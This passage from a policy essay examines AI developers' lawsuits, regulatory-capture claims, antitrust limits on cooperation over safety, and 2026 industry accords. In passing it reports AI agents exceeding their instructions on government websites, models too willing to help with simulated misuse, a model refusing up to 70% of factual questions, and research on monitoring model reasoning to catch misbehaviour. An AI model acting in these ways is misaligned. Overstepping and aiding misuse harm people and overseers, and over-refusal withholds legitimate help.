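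These rulings make sense for a case about a charitable trust, since the chance of extinction has no bearing on whether Musk's gifts came with conditions. They are also a good reason not to treat a trial between competitors as an inquiry into AI safety. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said a federal court might one day hold a trial about the harm AI does. The nonprofits' suit could become such a trial, though in a state court.

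Musk did more than the judge to weaken his own argument. He testified that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

### Do developers back safety rules to burden rivals?

Critics often say that AI companies talk about danger because they want regulations that only they can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want.

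Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the FTC, described in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. On this theory, safety campaigners are the Baptists and large AI developers are the bootleggers.

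Bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which helps explain why the bans passed. Their profit is little evidence of whether the bans were good policy, since the Baptists who also supported them may have been right about Sunday drinking.

A rule favours large companies most when compliance costs everyone the same amount. If it costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10%. Requiring a licence before a start-up can train a model would be worse, because a delay could put the start-up out of business. The licensing agency for the most capable models that Altman suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 therefore deserved more suspicion than most proposals.

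SB 53 is a good test of the charge because developers took different sides on it. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and control catastrophic risks, makes developers of the most capable models report serious safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small start-up in the example above would pay nothing to meet those duties, so the law is a poor way to keep newcomers out.

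Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it passed. It had first published a safety policy in 2023, so the new duties would cost it little, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict of a supporter. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published similar policies by September 2025. The law mostly made it harder for all five companies to abandon their promises. That could benefit the public, and also Anthropic if it intended to keep its own promises.

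The other large developers didn't behave like bootleggers. OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking him to accept other safety arrangements in place of the state's requirements. Calvin says this would have exempted any company doing evaluation work with the federal government. According to The Decoder, Kwon insists that OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and only sought to harmonise it with other standards. The exemption Calvin describes would have covered OpenAI, so his account seems more accurate. Press reports said Meta lobbied against the bill too, and several technology trade groups opposed it. Encode, which had three staff, was one of the bill's official sponsors.

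The fight over SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was similar. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. The three companies' opposition is evidence against the idea that the largest developers secretly wanted California to regulate them.

The general charge of regulatory capture is therefore weak for these two bills, but it is stronger for the limits on chip sales to China, which cost Anthropic almost nothing.

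### How suspicion affects trust

Little or no research seems to have measured how a speaker's commercial interest changes trust in warnings about AI, but older experiments on other subjects are suggestive. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. People seem to find speakers more persuasive when they argue against their own interests.

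Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested the opposite case in 2012. They gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government had. They discounted company-funded trials whether or not the trials were rigorous.

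If the public treats AI companies as those doctors treated drug companies, it will discount good evidence about a rival's model along with the bad. Developers might then do better to publish evidence against themselves. When OpenAI discloses that its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate, so an audience has more reason to believe it than the same accusation from Musk.

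## What these tactics do to cooperation between developers

OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, but a developer can't safely publish everything it learns. For example, instructions that trick a model into helping with a biological weapon would be most useful to people who shouldn't have them. The developer could still privately warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Companies that are suing one another have reasons not to share such warnings, though they have cooperated more than you would expect from their lawsuits.

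### What developers could do together

The simplest form of cooperation is sharing information. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, for this and other safety work. Its members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats (such as particular attackers and their methods), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

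The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. A company can file such a notice without trusting its competitors, but it needs that trust to share information with them.

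Developers could also test one another's models, agree on common safety standards, or agree to slow down.

| Form of cooperation | What a company gives up | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and weaknesses | Some secrecy | Low, if prices and product plans stay out of it |
| Testing one another's models | Control over embarrassing results | Low |
| Common standards | The cost of meeting them | Moderate, and higher if they shut out a competitor |
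| An agreed slowdown | Revenue, and perhaps its lead | High |

### Why competitors might cooperate

Suppose two developers decide every month whether to share what they know about new dangers. If both share, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5 for learning about its competitor's weaknesses while hiding its own.

The two companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores more that month by staying silent, whatever the other does (5 points instead of 3 if the other speaks, 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't). If they make this choice only once, both therefore stay silent and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had spoken.

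Repetition can solve the problem. Suppose each company shares until the other fails to, and then never shares again. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the future, so that a point next month is worth δ points today. Sharing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 points now and 1 point a month afterwards, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Suppose a legal conflict reduces the reward for sharing from 3 to 2.5, because lawyers have to check every message and remove some of the useful parts. The threshold rises to (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.625. Two companies with a δ of 0.6 would have cooperated before the conflict, when sharing was worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. During the conflict, sharing is worth only 6.25, less than cheating, so they stop cooperating. Companies with a δ of 0.9 would still cooperate.

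A conflict may also lower δ, because a plaintiff asking a court to dismantle its competitor has less reason to expect a long relationship with it.

The temptation to cheat matters as much as the reward. A company gives up almost nothing by sharing an attacker's internet address, so keeping it secret might earn 3.2 points instead of 5. The threshold is then only 0.09, and the same legal conflict raises it to 0.32. Lawsuits should therefore end cooperation that requires large sacrifices, such as an agreed slowdown, long before they end cooperation that requires small ones.

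This assumes that each company notices cheating after a month. If noticing takes two months, the cheater collects 5 points twice, and δ has to be at least 0.71 even without a lawsuit. A company can't easily tell what a competitor is withholding, so outside inspectors could help cooperation by exposing cheating sooner. The points are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI companies.

### How a lawsuit gets in the way

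If OpenAI emailed SpaceXAI about a weakness in ChatGPT, Musk's lawyers could get the email without discovery. Other people suing OpenAI could subpoena SpaceXAI's copy. If SpaceXAI failed to fix the same weakness in Grok, a plaintiff could also use the email to prove that SpaceXAI knew about it. Judges can limit who sees confidential documents, but the lawyers in the case can usually still use them.

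Receiving a competitor's technical details carries another risk, because the company may later have to prove that it didn't use them in a product. Now that Apple has asked to inspect OpenAI's devices and storage systems, a careful lawyer might prefer that a client never receive a competitor's secrets.

Professional rules generally stop lawyers on one side from speaking to the other side's executives without the consent of that side's lawyers. The executives may still talk to each other, but their lawyers will usually tell them to avoid anything related to the case. Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so almost any conversation about safety could have been related to the case.

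Legal caution slows cooperation even between companies on better terms. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Personal distrust is harder to measure. OpenAI suspected independent nonprofits of working for Musk and subpoenaed them, so it would probably distrust a safety warning from Musk himself. No developer is publicly known to have withheld a warning because of a lawsuit, but outsiders probably wouldn't find out if one did.

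### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically, or "per se", illegal, including those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Testing models and sharing safety information normally belong in the second group. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that US authorities have accepted that collaboration between competitors can help customers, and argues that AI companies can work together if they have suitable antitrust procedures.

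A joint pause is much riskier under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers a contract under which developers would have a third party test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would tell the others, and all of them would pause similar work until they met certain safety thresholds. A court might treat this agreement to cut research, development and supply as a restriction of output and hold it illegal per se.

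Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would be dangerous, but the court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting it. An agreement between AI developers to pause might make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' alleged agreement made cars dirtier, but both involve competitors agreeing to develop something more slowly.

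Standards can also harm a company that didn't help write them. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue a trade association that had refused it a seal of approval. Gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal, and the manufacturer said its competitors had influenced the tests. If three AI developers created a safety certificate and large customers began to demand it, an excluded developer could bring a similar suit. A standards body would be legally safer if it published its tests and let every developer apply.

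US antitrust authorities have given developers little recent guidance on cooperation. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI safety but wanted more guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have submitted. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the 1978 ruling might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

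A business review letter would reduce the risk of a government case, but it wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have several ways to work together, with varying degrees of protection.

The safest way to arrange a slowdown is probably to persuade the government to order one. Petitioning immunity protects competitors who lobby together, even if they want less competition, and complying with a law isn't a private agreement. The government can also supervise voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

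### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On the morning of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers had to "pace the frontier". Musk wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed 90 minutes after that, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction that evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk and Altman both agreed with Amodei although they had faced each other in court that spring and Musk's companies were still suing OpenAI in Texas.

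Amodei wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. In the model above, such evaluators could help catch a cheat sooner, but only if they were allowed to tell the other companies what they found.

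Amodei also hoped that the leading developers would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss some safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks, and compared this to airlines helping one another prevent accidents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). Airlines share safety data but don't agree to limit their flights, so the comparison doesn't extend to the limits on progress that Amodei wanted.

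Subscribers sued all four executives' companies six days after the essay. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite no internal documents. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. A developer that asks in public whether cooperation is legal may therefore be giving a future plaintiff evidence.

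The claim looks weak so far. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and none of the four executives promised the others a particular pace. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. Altman's statement that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" helps the plaintiffs a little, but a company is free to slow down on its own.

A signed agreement to slow down would carry much more legal risk. If 30 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a jury found that the agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less, the damages would be $12 each, or $360 million a year. Tripled, that would be about $1.1 billion, and each company could be liable for all of it. OpenAI or Google could pay that, but it is enough money that their lawyers would take the risk seriously.

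The waiver attracted opposition from several directions:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption, Huamani reports.
- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver.
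- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

The Trump administration described the companies' later approaches to Congress and regulators as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreed slowdown would protect whoever was ahead when it began. But years of developers suing one another while invoking safety probably also made officials more suspicious.

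### What developers have done together

Developers have cooperated on several projects despite their disputes. In March 2025, all of the Frontier Model Forum's members, including Meta and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement that covers warnings about dangerous capabilities. Meta's letter asking California to stop OpenAI's restructuring, sent less than four months earlier, evidently didn't prevent the two companies from signing. The agreement was in operation by February 2026, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum hasn't published the warnings, so outsiders can't judge how useful they are.

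Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the forum to share information about competitors that copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. They had a commercial reason to do this, so it is weaker evidence that they would share information for the sake of safety when doing so would hurt their business.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in late July, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service,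 but promised to keep access open for safety tests.

Researchers at rival developers also work together. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and warned that future training methods could make that reasoning less reliable. Such research is fairly easy to share because it can help every developer without revealing anyone's next product.

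OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to create a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to start it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That oversight is an important part of the stockbrokers' organisation, which works under a federal regulator, the SEC.

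The White House got Musk's company and OpenAI to make the same commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the meeting was attended by Musk and OpenAI's Brockman, whom Musk had tried to have removed from his job.

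The accord required very little trust between the signatories, because each company promised to supervise itself and none had to tell a competitor anything. The accord also left out the slowdown that four of the companies' leaders had endorsed 17 days earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it, though it leaves room for federal legislation later.

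### Helping a competitor

In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and on 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief supporting it. The signatories included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). They called the label "an improper and arbitrary use of power", as quoted in *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (Business Today, 2026).

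The brief supporting Anthropic came from individual employees of rival developers, whose employers had mixed interests. OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. But the government could give any developer the same label it gave Anthropic, so helping Anthropic also protected the employees' own companies. The brief is good evidence that commercial rivalry hasn't destroyed the professional ties between researchers, many of whom have worked for more than one of these companies.

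Rivals also do business with one another. Anthropic is apparently a large customer of SpaceX, and OpenAI began renting computing power from Google in 2025. These deals are easier than safety cooperation because both sides benefit commercially and a court can enforce the contract, whereas nobody pays a developer for warning a competitor about a dangerous flaw.

### Who stays out

Musk's AI company, xAI, isn't among the Frontier Model Forum's announced members or the three companies planning the standards body. The forum began seven months before Musk first sued OpenAI, so his lawsuits can't be the original reason xAI didn't join. The forum also asked members to show a strong commitment to safety, and xAI had published little about its safety work for much of this period. xAI also isn't known to have exchanged safety tests with Google or Anthropic, though it isn't suing either of them.

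The lawsuits may still have kept it out later, because joining the forum would mean exchanging sensitive information with OpenAI. Lawyers on either side would have good reason to object to that.

Musk's company, xAI, has been much more willing to make commitments to governments. In May 2024, while his first lawsuit was pending, xAI and OpenAI both signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul. In 2025 both accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI, which Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. xAI has also agreed to let the US government test its models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

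This pattern suggests that legal conflict narrows cooperation without ending it. Musk's company and OpenAI are willing to make similar promises to a government while they fight in court, but they have no known arrangement to warn each other directly. If its officials have the skill and the will, a government can pass on a warning without revealing which company sent it, and can inspect both companies without either having to trust the other. The administration that arranged the September accord also opposed the antitrust exemption and wanted developers to press ahead, so it was unlikely to broker a slowdown.
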